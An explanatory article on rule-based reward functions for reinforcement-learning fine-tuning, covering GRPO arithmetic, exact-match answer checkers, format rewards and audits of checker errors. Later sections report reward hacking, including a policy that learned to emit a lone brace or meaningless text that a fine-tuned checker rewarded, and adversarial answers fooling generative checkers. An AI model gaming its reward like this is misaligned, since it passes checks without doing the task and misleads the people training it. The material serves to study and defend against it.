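# Rule-based reward functions for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models: exact-match, banned-token and embedding-similarity rewards

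## What a rule-based reward is and how it changes a model

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model, which can already write fluent text, produces several outputs for a prompt. Each output receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In many systems, the reward comes from a second neural network trained on human preferences. A rule-based reward comes instead from a short, fixed program, which may compare the final answer with an answer key, search the text for a forbidden word, or use numerical representations of meaning (embeddings) to measure how similar the text is to a reference text. Such programs need little computation and always give the same output the same score. However, they measure only what their developers have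 written into the code, so their usefulness depends on how closely the programmed test matches the property the developers want.

### One prompt and eight rollouts

Take the prompt: "Pens cost 3 dollars each, with 4 dollars off any order of ten or more. What do 12 pens cost? End with 'Answer:' and a number." The right answer is 32. A reward function for this prompt needs only a few lines of Python:

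```python
def reward(output, reference):
    final = output.split("Answer:")[-1].strip()
    return 1.0 if final == reference else 0.0
```

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output:

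$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ the output, $o_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\theta$ the weights. The distribution $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and a rollout is one complete output drawn from it. Because the draw is random, eight rollouts for the pen question will differ. Suppose two end in 32, four end in 36 because the model left out the discount, and two end in 40 because it added the discount instead of subtracting it. The function returns 1 for the two that end in 32 and 0 for the other six.

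An algorithm now has to turn eight rewards into a change of weights. The most common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group as its yardstick. Each rollout $i$ gets an advantage:

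$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ the number of rollouts in the group, $\bar r$ their mean reward and $s$ the standard deviation of their rewards.

For the pen question the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5; dividing by eight and taking the root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and an incorrect one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (Software that divides by seven, as the formula for a sample does, gets +1.62 and −0.54. Little hangs on the difference.)

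The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update and its size sets the strength. For every token there is a direction in which to move the weights that makes the token more probable, and the update adds these directions up, each multiplied by the advantage of the rollout it came from:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this core, without the division by the standard deviation, from general policy gradient theory. The full algorithm adds a clipping rule, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction the advantage favours, further movement no longer increases the objective. It also averages over the tokens of each rollout so that long outputs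 do not dominate.

With a pass-or-fail reward the sum collapses into something easy to picture. Write $p$ for the share of rewarded rollouts, and $\bar\psi_+$ and $\bar\psi_-$ for the average direction that makes a rewarded and an unrewarded rollout more likely. Then

$$g = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(\bar\psi_+ - \bar\psi_-\right)$$

The rule splits the group into rollouts with higher and lower reward, and the update shifts the policy towards the first set and away from the second. This affects every feature that differs between the two sets, including those the function doesn't check. All the tokens in a rollout carry the same advantage, so, as Mishra and colleagues point out, filler gets as much credit as the decisive step. If both correct rollouts happen to open with "Let us compute" and the six wrong ones do not, the update makes that opening more likely too, although the function above checks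 nothing before "Answer:".

The balance between reward and punishment shifts with the number of successes:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone success or a lone failure in a group has a large effect on the update. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so all the numerators are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) When all rollouts fail or all succeed, the algorithm has no better and worse answers to compare. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe that trains models on mathematics before other subjects, discards every group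 whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

A rule can therefore make a behaviour more frequent only after the policy has sampled it. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time, compared with about 47% for a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used. If the policy never solves the problem, increasing the group size does not help.

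Many versions of the objective also subtract a KL penalty, a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty discourages updates that raise reward by moving the model far from the text it used to write. Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, explain that it was introduced because a policy that strays far can get undeserved high scores from a learned reward model by producing text unlike any the reward model was trained to score. This reason doesn't apply to a fixed program, which has no training data, and some recent recipes drop the penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum*, which does so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Dropping it may still be risky, since a short program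 checks even less of the text than a reward model does. When Padula and Soemers removed the penalty in a task of writing positive film reviews, reward rose faster and ended higher, but they could not rule out that style and grammar had suffered.

### Three rewards

An exact-match reward compares the final answer with a reference answer $a$:

$$R_{\text{match}}(o) = \mathbf{1}\left[\,N(\text{ans}(o)) = N(a)\,\right]$$

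The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The function $\text{ans}$ extracts the final answer from the output, and $N$ normalises it, for instance by removing spaces or units. A program that does all this is called an answer checker. In the minimal checker from the pen example, $\text{ans}$ takes the text after "Answer:" and $N$ removes the surrounding spaces.

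A banned-string penalty subtracts reward when any item from a list $B$ of forbidden characters, tokens, words or phrases occurs in the output:

$$R_{\text{ban}}(o) = -\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{some } b \in B \text{ occurs in } o\,\right]$$

In GRPO, the size of the penalty, $\lambda$, affects the advantages only when the penalty is added to other rewards. When the penalty is the only reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, so a penalty of 0.1 gives the same advantages as a penalty of 100.

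An embedding-similarity reward relies on an encoder $E$, a neural network that assigns each text a vector (its sentence embedding) and is meant to place texts of similar meaning close together. The output earns reward if its vector points in nearly the same direction as that of a reference text $y$:

$$R_{\text{sim}}(o) = \mathbf{1}\left[\,\cos\big(E(o), E(y)\big) \ge \tau\,\right], \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

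Here $\tau$ is the similarity threshold. A graded variant uses the cosine itself as the reward. Embedding-similarity rewards count as rule-based even though the encoder is a trained network, because the encoder stays frozen, it was not trained on preferences between outputs, and a given pair of texts always gets the same score.

### When the rule and the intended property disagree

Suppose one of the six failed rollouts had reached the right price but gave it as "Answer: 32 dollars". The function returns 0 because "32 dollars" does not exactly match "32". The rollout then gets an advantage of −0.58, and the update makes a correct solution less likely. This is a false negative, an output that has the intended property but that the rule rejects. A false positive is an output that the rule rewards although it lacks the property.

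*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, defines the two rates formally. If $r^*$ is the reward the designer intends and $\tilde r$ is the reward the program returns, the false-positive rate is $P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0)$ and the false-negative rate is $P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$. Two related quantities, precision and recall, appear throughout the literature. Precision is the share of rewarded outputs that have the property. Recall is the share of outputs with the property that are rewarded, which equals one minus the false-negative rate.

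Suppose 250 of 1,000 rollouts are correct, and a checker rewards 225 of those and 2 of the wrong ones. Its recall is 225/250 = 0.90 and its precision is 225/227 = 0.99. These figures resemble what Gupta and Joshi report for rule-based checkers on mathematics, a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. If the same checker, with the same two error rates, grades a weaker policy that gets only 10 of 1,000 problems right, it rewards 9 correct outputs and between 2 and 3 wrong ones, and its precision falls to about 0.77. Precision therefore depends on the policy as well as the checker, and it tends to be worst on hard problems, where a single rewarded rollout carries the largest advantage. How much damage these errors do depends above all on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

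These numbers can be interpreted only after someone has defined the intended property. A correctly written string search for "obviously" makes no errors if the aim is to keep that word out of the output, but if the aim is to stop the model from talking down to people, it rewards every condescending sentence that avoids the word. Similarly, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a true positive if the designer wants correct answers and a false positive if the designer wants sound reasoning.

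### Reward models, judges and OpenAI's "Rule-Based Rewards"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores outputs with a learned reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of pairs of outputs to predict which one people prefer. Padula and Soemers compared a trained network directly with a program on the film reviews. They first took the reward from DistilBERT, a small network fine-tuned on labelled reviews, and then from VADER, a rule-based sentiment program that returns a score between −1 and 1. Two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia 410M, improved steadily with either reward. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model for code improved with neither, which the researchers tentatively attributed to a software incompatibility. Judging by the reward curves, the program was an adequate substitute for the network when rewarding something as coarse as positive wording.

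GRPO works the same way wherever the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model. Training with it raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that grades an output according to instructions. It can assess tone or helpfulness, which no short program can, but its grades may vary from run to run. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to the company's hosted service, recommends that customers who need deterministic scores use code instead.

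OpenAI attached the name "Rule Based Rewards" to a method that belongs with the judges. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote down propositions in plain English, such as that a response contains a short apology, or that it contains judgmental language. A grader model answers yes or no to each one, and the probability that it puts on "yes" serves as an estimate that the proposition is true. A weighted sum of these estimates $\phi_i$ joins the score of an ordinary reward model:

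$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ on synthetic examples with a known ranking. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for a baseline trained for helpfulness alone. Because the rules are sentences, the reward depends on how well a model interprets them. On 518 completions that the researchers labelled by hand, the smallest grader model was right about 44% of the time and the largest about 94%. A string search doesn't have this variation in accuracy, but it can't recognise a judgmental tone.

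### Where the practice came from

Training on a computed score is older than large language models. In the 2010s, researchers in machine translation and summarisation used reinforcement learning to raise BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that count the word sequences an output shares with a reference text. Early attempts at harder tasks without a learned reward model were discouraging. In 2024, Padula and Soemers used PPO with a programmed reward to teach models to add five single-digit numbers step by step. They had limited success and concluded that such direct training may suit minor changes better than new tasks.

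*Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open models from the Allen Institute for AI, named the practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the RLHF objective, replaced the reward model with a verification function, and trained with PPO. Earlier work, which the paper acknowledges, had done this for mathematics alone. *Tulu 3* added instructions that a program can check and made the method one stage of a general pipeline. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, made RLVR popular by combining GRPO with a reward for accuracy and one for format. By late 2026, Gupta and Joshi described RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models. The pessimism of 2024 about arithmetic now looks mistaken, but the doubt about entirely new tasks is more defensible, because a group of responses without a single success produces no update.

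### What services and libraries offer in late 2026

Hosted services let customers upload prompts and define a reward without running training hardware. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a string check with four operations: equal, not equal, case-sensitive contains, and case-insensitive contains. It also describes text-similarity scores (including BLEU, ROUGE and fuzzy string matching), arbitrary Python code, model judges, and a "multigrader" that combines several scores with a formula. The string check has no "does not contain" operation, so a banned-word rule needs either Python code or a multigrader formula that subtracts the "contains" score. OpenAI also offers embedding similarity, but only for evaluation, not as a training reward.

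OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations new to the platform on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers can no longer create jobs from January 6, 2027. Its evaluation platform, the only place where the embedding score works, is scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026.

Microsoft offers nearly the same graders, without the embedding score, for OpenAI's o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. Its Python graders have no network access and are limited to two minutes and two gigabytes of memory. The provided packages include no sentence encoder, so an embedding-similarity reward is hard to build there even with custom code.

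Amazon's Bedrock service is more permissive. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, a customer's function on Amazon's Lambda platform returns the reward. The function may run for up to fifteen minutes and call external services, so it could use an encoder. For Amazon's own Nova models, AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* lists rule-based graders under the name RLVR and adds templates for common tasks such as format validation.

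Developers who train on their own machines face none of these restrictions. The quick-start script in the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's guide to a widely used open library, passes a ready-made accuracy reward to the library's GRPO trainer. An earlier version of the guide uses a small Python function written by the user. *Reward Function*, part of the documentation for Swift, another open library, lists five built-in rules: accuracy, format, cosine, repetition and a soft penalty for excessive length. The "cosine" rule adjusts the reward according to the length of the output and does not involve embeddings.

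## Exact-match rewards: extracting, normalising and comparing an answer

The checker for the pen question can be very short because there is practically only one way to write 32. Most mathematical answers can be written in several ways. A probability of one half may appear as "1/2", as "0.5", as "0.5." when the model ends its sentence with a full stop, or as `\frac{2}{4}` in LaTeX, the markup language models usually use for formulas. These are all the same number, so a reward for correct answers should normally accept any of them. Whether it does depends on how the program extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference.

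### Four ways to write one half

The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, typically inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command or between two tags, and the program extracts the text there. A pattern that reads up to the first closing brace turns `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` into `\frac{1`, so a correct answer is lost before it can be compared. Counting opening and closing braces avoids this. The programmer must also decide what happens when an output contains two boxes, or none. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from *Tulu 3* that answer extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

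Normalisation then removes differences that carry no meaning, and comparison settles the reward. A small version of both steps might look like this:

```python
import re
from fractions import Fraction

def normalise(s):
    s = s.strip().rstrip(".")                   # "0.5." becomes "0.5"
    return re.sub(r"\\d?frac\{(\d+)\}\{(\d+)\}",
                  r"\1/\2", s)                  # \frac{2}{4} becomes 2/4

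def same_number(answer, reference):
    return Fraction(normalise(answer)) == Fraction(normalise(reference))
```

With "1/2" as the reference, the four answers fare as follows:

| Extracted answer | Raw strings | Normalised strings | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| `0.5` | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| `0.5.` | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| `\frac{2}{4}` | rejected | rejected | accepted |

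The normaliser turns the last answer into "2/4", which still doesn't match the string "1/2". Normalisation would help more if the reference were "0.5", because "0.5." would then match. Comparing the answers as numbers accepts all of them, but only because they were normalised first. Python's `Fraction` raises an error on the raw text "0.5.", and the training script has to turn that error into a reward, most likely 0.

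Exact fractions don't cover answers that a model has rounded. Many checkers therefore accept a number $x$ if it lies within a relative tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the reference $a$:

$$|x - a| \le \varepsilon\,|a|$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the answer 85.71 matches 600/7 (the relative error is 0.00005), but 85.7 doesn't (0.00017). Answers that contain variables need symbolic comparison. An algebra library such as SymPy subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero, so $(1-p^2)/3$ can match $(-p^2+1)/3$. Some checkers run the three comparisons in turn, fastest first, and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds.

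When a task asks for an answer in a particular form, the strict string comparison in the table tests the intended property more closely than a symbolic checker does. If the prompt is "Write 2/4 in lowest terms", a symbolic checker gives full reward to a model that copies "2/4" from the question, because 2/4 equals 1/2. It also gives full reward to a model that returns $x^2-1$ when asked to factor $x^2-1$.

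### DeepSeek-R1's two rules

The best-known use of such a checker is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, starting directly from a pretrained model that had seen no worked demonstrations. The prompt template asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. For each question the policy produced 16 rollouts, and two rules scored them:

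$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward was for correct answers. In mathematics, the model had to state its result in a specified place, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the reference. In competition programming, a compiler and a set of test cases were used to check the code. The format reward went to outputs that enclosed the reasoning in the designated tags. The two rewards had equal weight. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computation and complicates the process.

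The advantage formula determines how the accuracy and format rewards interact. Suppose each rule gives a reward of 1 when satisfied, and eight rollouts early in training all have wrong answers, but four have the tags in place. With the accuracy reward alone, all eight score zero and there is no update. Adding the format reward gives the four tagged rollouts an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the policy learns to use the tags before it has solved anything. Once all eight rollouts have the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean, so only differences in accuracy affect the advantages. How much the format reward contributes should depend on how often the starting model already uses the tags.

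DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was unpleasant to read even with correct tags, because it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which neither rule checked. For the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward term equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

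### What a format reward adds and what it costs

Later experiments give conflicting results on whether the format term is worth having. It may be unnecessary, because a checker that reads only the text between the answer tags already gives 0 to a correct answer placed anywhere else. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) relied on this and used a single binary reward for an exact match inside the tags. With a suitable prompt, the base model already produced well-formed answers with high probability, and the accuracy reward alone quickly reinforced the format. The paper also warns that more complicated reward functions could leave room for reward hacking.

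This built-in format rule can harm weaker starting models. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and found that requiring a box penalises exploration in models that struggle to follow instructions. The requirement lowered the performance these models eventually reached and often led to overthinking. The researchers settled on a reward of +1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with simpler prompts for some of the weaker models. Under that reward, average accuracy over a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These gains show that training can work without a format reward, but they don't measure the effect of adding one.

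*FrameThinker* (2025), a project on long videos in which the model chooses which frames to inspect, ran into a different problem. With a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped inspecting frames. Suppose, for illustration, that a blind guess is right 25% of the time and always well formed, while an attempt to inspect frames is well formed 60% of the time and right in half of those cases. Without a format reward, the guess averages 0.25 and the attempt 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so training favours inspecting frames. With a format reward of 1, the guess averages 1.25 and the attempt 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90, so training favours guessing. The researchers dropped the format reward because a malformed action already ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward, which they considered a sufficient penalty.

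Other evidence favours rewarding format. In *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains tool-using agents in synthetic environments, rewarding correct format at each step quickly reduced format errors and shortened the average rollout by about 27%. Without this reward, more than 20% of outputs still had format errors after 50 optimisation steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. *SSRL* (2025) trained models to answer search questions from their own stored knowledge in a prescribed sequence of thinking, searching and gathering information. The format reward improved results on every benchmark tested, for both base and instruction-tuned models, and responses grew drastically longer without it. However, in *TPRU* (2026), a study of how models understand procedures shown in images, removing the format reward from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered performance only marginally.

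The format reward helped most where a malformed output breaks the next step, as a bad tool call does, and it hardly mattered where the model could complete the task without it. *Agent World Model* and *FrameThinker* are harder to reconcile, since both involve actions. A plausible explanation is that *Agent World Model* rewarded well-formed tool calls step by step, whereas in *FrameThinker* a model could earn the format reward without acting. If so, before adding a format reward, a designer should check how much a minimal well-formed output would earn.

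### An audit of four checkers

A format reward gets an answer into the right place, but a checker must still judge it correctly. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested how reliably checkers do this, without using a language model. She applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 from existing mathematics datasets and 2,000 generated. Many of the transformations preserve the meaning by construction, such as adding a space, swapping one LaTeX fraction command for another, or writing a fraction unreduced. If a checker rejects one of these rewrites, that is a false negative, and nobody has to adjudicate it. Other transformations change the meaning, for instance by adding one to the answer, so accepting the result is a false positive. Four checkers returned 307,420 verdicts in all.

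The four were Hugging Face's Math-Verify library in its default LaTeX mode, the same library restricted to plain expressions, a string normaliser descended from the *DeepSeekMath* code, and a cascade that tries string equality, then numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, then SymPy. Xin scored each one only on forms of answer it claims to handle, so a normaliser that makes no claim about unreduced fractions loses nothing by rejecting them. That is fair to the programmers, but in training a rejection costs the policy its reward whatever the checker promised. Her counts make it possible to work out the acceptance rate over all 31,266 meaning-preserving rewrites as well:

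| Checker | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

On either count, the acceptance rate varies by more than 40 points depending on the checker. The two configurations of the Math-Verify library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. On the answers from existing datasets alone, the range of acceptance rates narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the cascade accepts slightly more answers than the string normaliser.

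Most rejections had trivial causes. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in LaTeX mode and 74.1% in plain mode. Both modes accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop followed. In LaTeX mode, Math-Verify rejected none of the 2,062 unreduced fractions but 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation variants. The string normaliser showed the opposite pattern, rejecting every unreduced fraction but only 4.4% of the whitespace and punctuation variants.

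The cascade was right about every rewrite for which it returned a verdict, but it crashed or otherwise returned nothing on 12.7% of the rewrites, including all the unreduced fractions. A developer who logs only the average reward could not tell a crash from a wrong answer.

As Xin acknowledges, her percentages are not error rates for a training run. Models don't produce the 43 transformations in equal proportions, and she didn't train a model with any of the checkers. But the audit does show that scores on the same benchmark can mean different things depending on how the checker is configured. For example, a model that habitually ends its boxed answers with a full stop could score much lower under one configuration than under another.

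### Why 10,001 can pass for 10,000

Xin also found that the cascade wrongly accepted off-by-one answers when the reference was 10,000 or more. It accepted all 206 of these and rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

This happens because the tolerance is relative, so the accepted margin grows with the reference answer. With a tolerance of 0.0001, an answer of 1,001 to a reference of 1,000 has a relative error of 1/1,000 = 0.001 and is rejected. An answer of 10,001 to a reference of 10,000 has an error of 1/10,000 = 0.0001, which is just within the tolerance. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 objects from 20, and a model could miscount them by up to 18 and still earn full reward. The false-positive rate across all 1,287 off-by-one tests was 16.0%, but this average is not representative of either small or large numbers.

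This error comes from the same tolerance that correctly accepts 85.71 for 600/7. A programmer can keep the tolerance for measured or rounded quantities and require exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number, since counting problems have no rounding error.

### Checkers on real model outputs

Answers written by models are more direct evidence than rewrites generated by a script. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and collected two model responses per problem, 8,000 in total. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference answer. On 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

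The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was about 99% or higher on every dataset, but recall was lower. The checker in the Verl training library, which mainly matches strings, accepted 86% of correct answers on average, and only 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets. The other two, Math-Verify and one from the Qwen team, parse LaTeX and averaged 92% to 93% recall. (Gupta and Joshi's survey reports these recall figures.) On a set of general-science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

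Two of the rejected answers show how different equivalent answers can look. In a geometry problem, the reference was $\pi/4$ and the model answered 45°. In a counting problem, the reference was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four items from $n$, and the model wrote out $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. A programmer could add a rule for either case, but degrees and radians are interchangeable only if the question is about an angle, and that cannot be determined from the answer alone.

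Recall was also lower for stronger models. With Math-Verify, it averaged 92% on responses from the two long-reasoning models in the study, well below the figure for weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve and whose correct answers the rules misjudge. As the policy improves during training, the checker rejects a larger share of its correct answers, and GRPO makes those answers less likely.

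### Asking a model to recheck rejected answers

Since acceptances are nearly always right and rejections often aren't, the obvious repair is to recheck only the rejections. In the hybrid checker that Huang and colleagues tested, a small language model compares the answer with the reference whenever the rules say no:

$$R_{\text{hybrid}} = \max\left(R_{\text{rule}},\, R_{\text{model}}\right)$$

Because the reward is the maximum of the two scores, the model can add rewards but never remove them. It recovers false negatives but introduces its own false positives. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second stage, recall rose by about three percentage points, while precision averaged about 98% but was about 95% on Skywork-OR1.

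The researchers used this hybrid to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared it with Math-Verify alone. The best average score across six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3 with the hybrid and 55.0 with Math-Verify alone, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. On general science, where the rules missed more than half of the correct answers, a hybrid with a different second-stage model gave a score 3.6 points higher than the rules did on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

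Training with a more accurate second stage then gave worse results. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 checking examples, which raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on answers that the rules had rejected. In training, the reward looked normal for about 450 steps and then surged. An oracle reward from GPT-4o, tracked for comparison, did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text, which the checker approved. The best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6, barely above the rules alone. In a repeat of the experiment on Skywork-OR1, the fine-tuned checker scored 55.5, below the 58.7 for the rules alone.

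Static accuracy had not revealed the problem, so the researchers tested a range of checkers on 13 kinds of adversarial answer. Generative checkers, which write out some reasoning before the verdict, were vulnerable whether or not they had been fine-tuned; one accepted 77.9% of the wrong answers disguised as explanations. The off-the-shelf model from the successful hybrid accepted 23.6% of empty symbols, and the researchers suspect that training with it worked only because their policy was too weak to exploit it. The xVerify checkers, which return a verdict without reasoning, accepted hardly any adversarial answers in the main categories. In a training run with the larger xVerify model, the gap between training reward and oracle reward never exceeded 0.004. The rules alone showed no divergence in these runs either, though fixed rules have exploitable errors of their own, which a later section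 covers.

### How many rejected answers were right?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied the same problem by examining rejected answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of over 250,000 problems four times, and kept the responses that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. Two language models then judged these 226,000 responses, and both found the answer correct in 87,000 of them (38.5%). The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

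The 38% is a share of rejected responses, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all model responses. Unlike a false-negative rate, it depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose a checker has a recall of 90% and no false positives. If 600 of 1,000 rollouts are correct, it rejects 60 correct and 400 incorrect ones, so 13% of its rejections are mistakes. If 900 are correct, it rejects 90 correct and 100 incorrect ones, and the share rises to 47%. A figure of 38.5% is therefore compatible with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured. It is also useful for judging how far to trust a reward of zero.

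The largest group of false negatives had natural language in the answer or in the reference, such as "odd" where the reference reads "any odd number of participants". Formatting differences were the second largest group. Notation differences were third, such as an inequality in place of an interval, or two separate solutions in place of a plus-minus sign. Some entries in the researchers' taxonomy are open to argument. For example, they count 1.3% as correct where the reference is 1.27%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the task, so a person has to decide it rather than leave it to the parser.

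During GRPO training, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives at each step. Early on, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, whereas the language-model judges found none for only 35%. For the 15% of prompts where only the judges found a correct rollout, the policy had solved the problem at least once but received no update. A single correct rollout in a group would have had the largest advantage, but the checker's error reduced it to zero. False negatives also tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi report an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between checker failures in a group of eight, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If the reference is a fraction and the policy always writes decimals, all eight rollouts fail together.

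Xu and colleagues' remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 159,000 examples to answer only "True" or "False". Like the second stage of the hybrid above, it checks only answers that the rules have rejected. Because it writes no reasoning, it adds just 6% to the computation needed for training. The evidence about xVerify suggests that it should also be harder to fool than a checker that writes out its reasoning. Training with TinyV raised the average score over four benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

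Most of Qwen2.5-7B's average gain came from one of the four benchmarks, HardVerify-Math, where it improved from 58.64% to 68.68%. The researchers selected that benchmark's 250 questions because their answers are hard to check. Over the other three benchmarks, the model's average rose by only about 0.2 points, and its score on one of them fell. The corresponding gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 1.6 points. The training questions were also known to produce false negatives. However, Prime Verifier scored the other three benchmarks, so the evaluation may have missed some correct answers in unusual forms, the kind that TinyV had rewarded. A cautious reading is that correcting false negatives clearly helps on questions prone to them, but that its benefit for general mathematical ability is small or still unclear.

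### When exact match is enough

Exact match works well when the answer is short and has one canonical form, such as a whole number, a multiple-choice letter or a date in a prescribed format. AIME is convenient for training and testing partly because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The prompt can also specify a canonical form, for example "give a fraction in lowest terms, written a/b". Rejecting "0.5" then enforces an instruction, provided the model can already follow it. The experience of Zeng and colleagues with weak base models shows why that condition matters. If the prompt doesn't specify a form, rejecting "0.5" penalises a correct answer.

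However, restricting the training set to easily checked answers can reduce accuracy. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with simple answers from DeepScaleR, a popular collection, it scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math. Training on harder-to-check questions raised the score to 58.64% with rules alone and 68.68% with TinyV.

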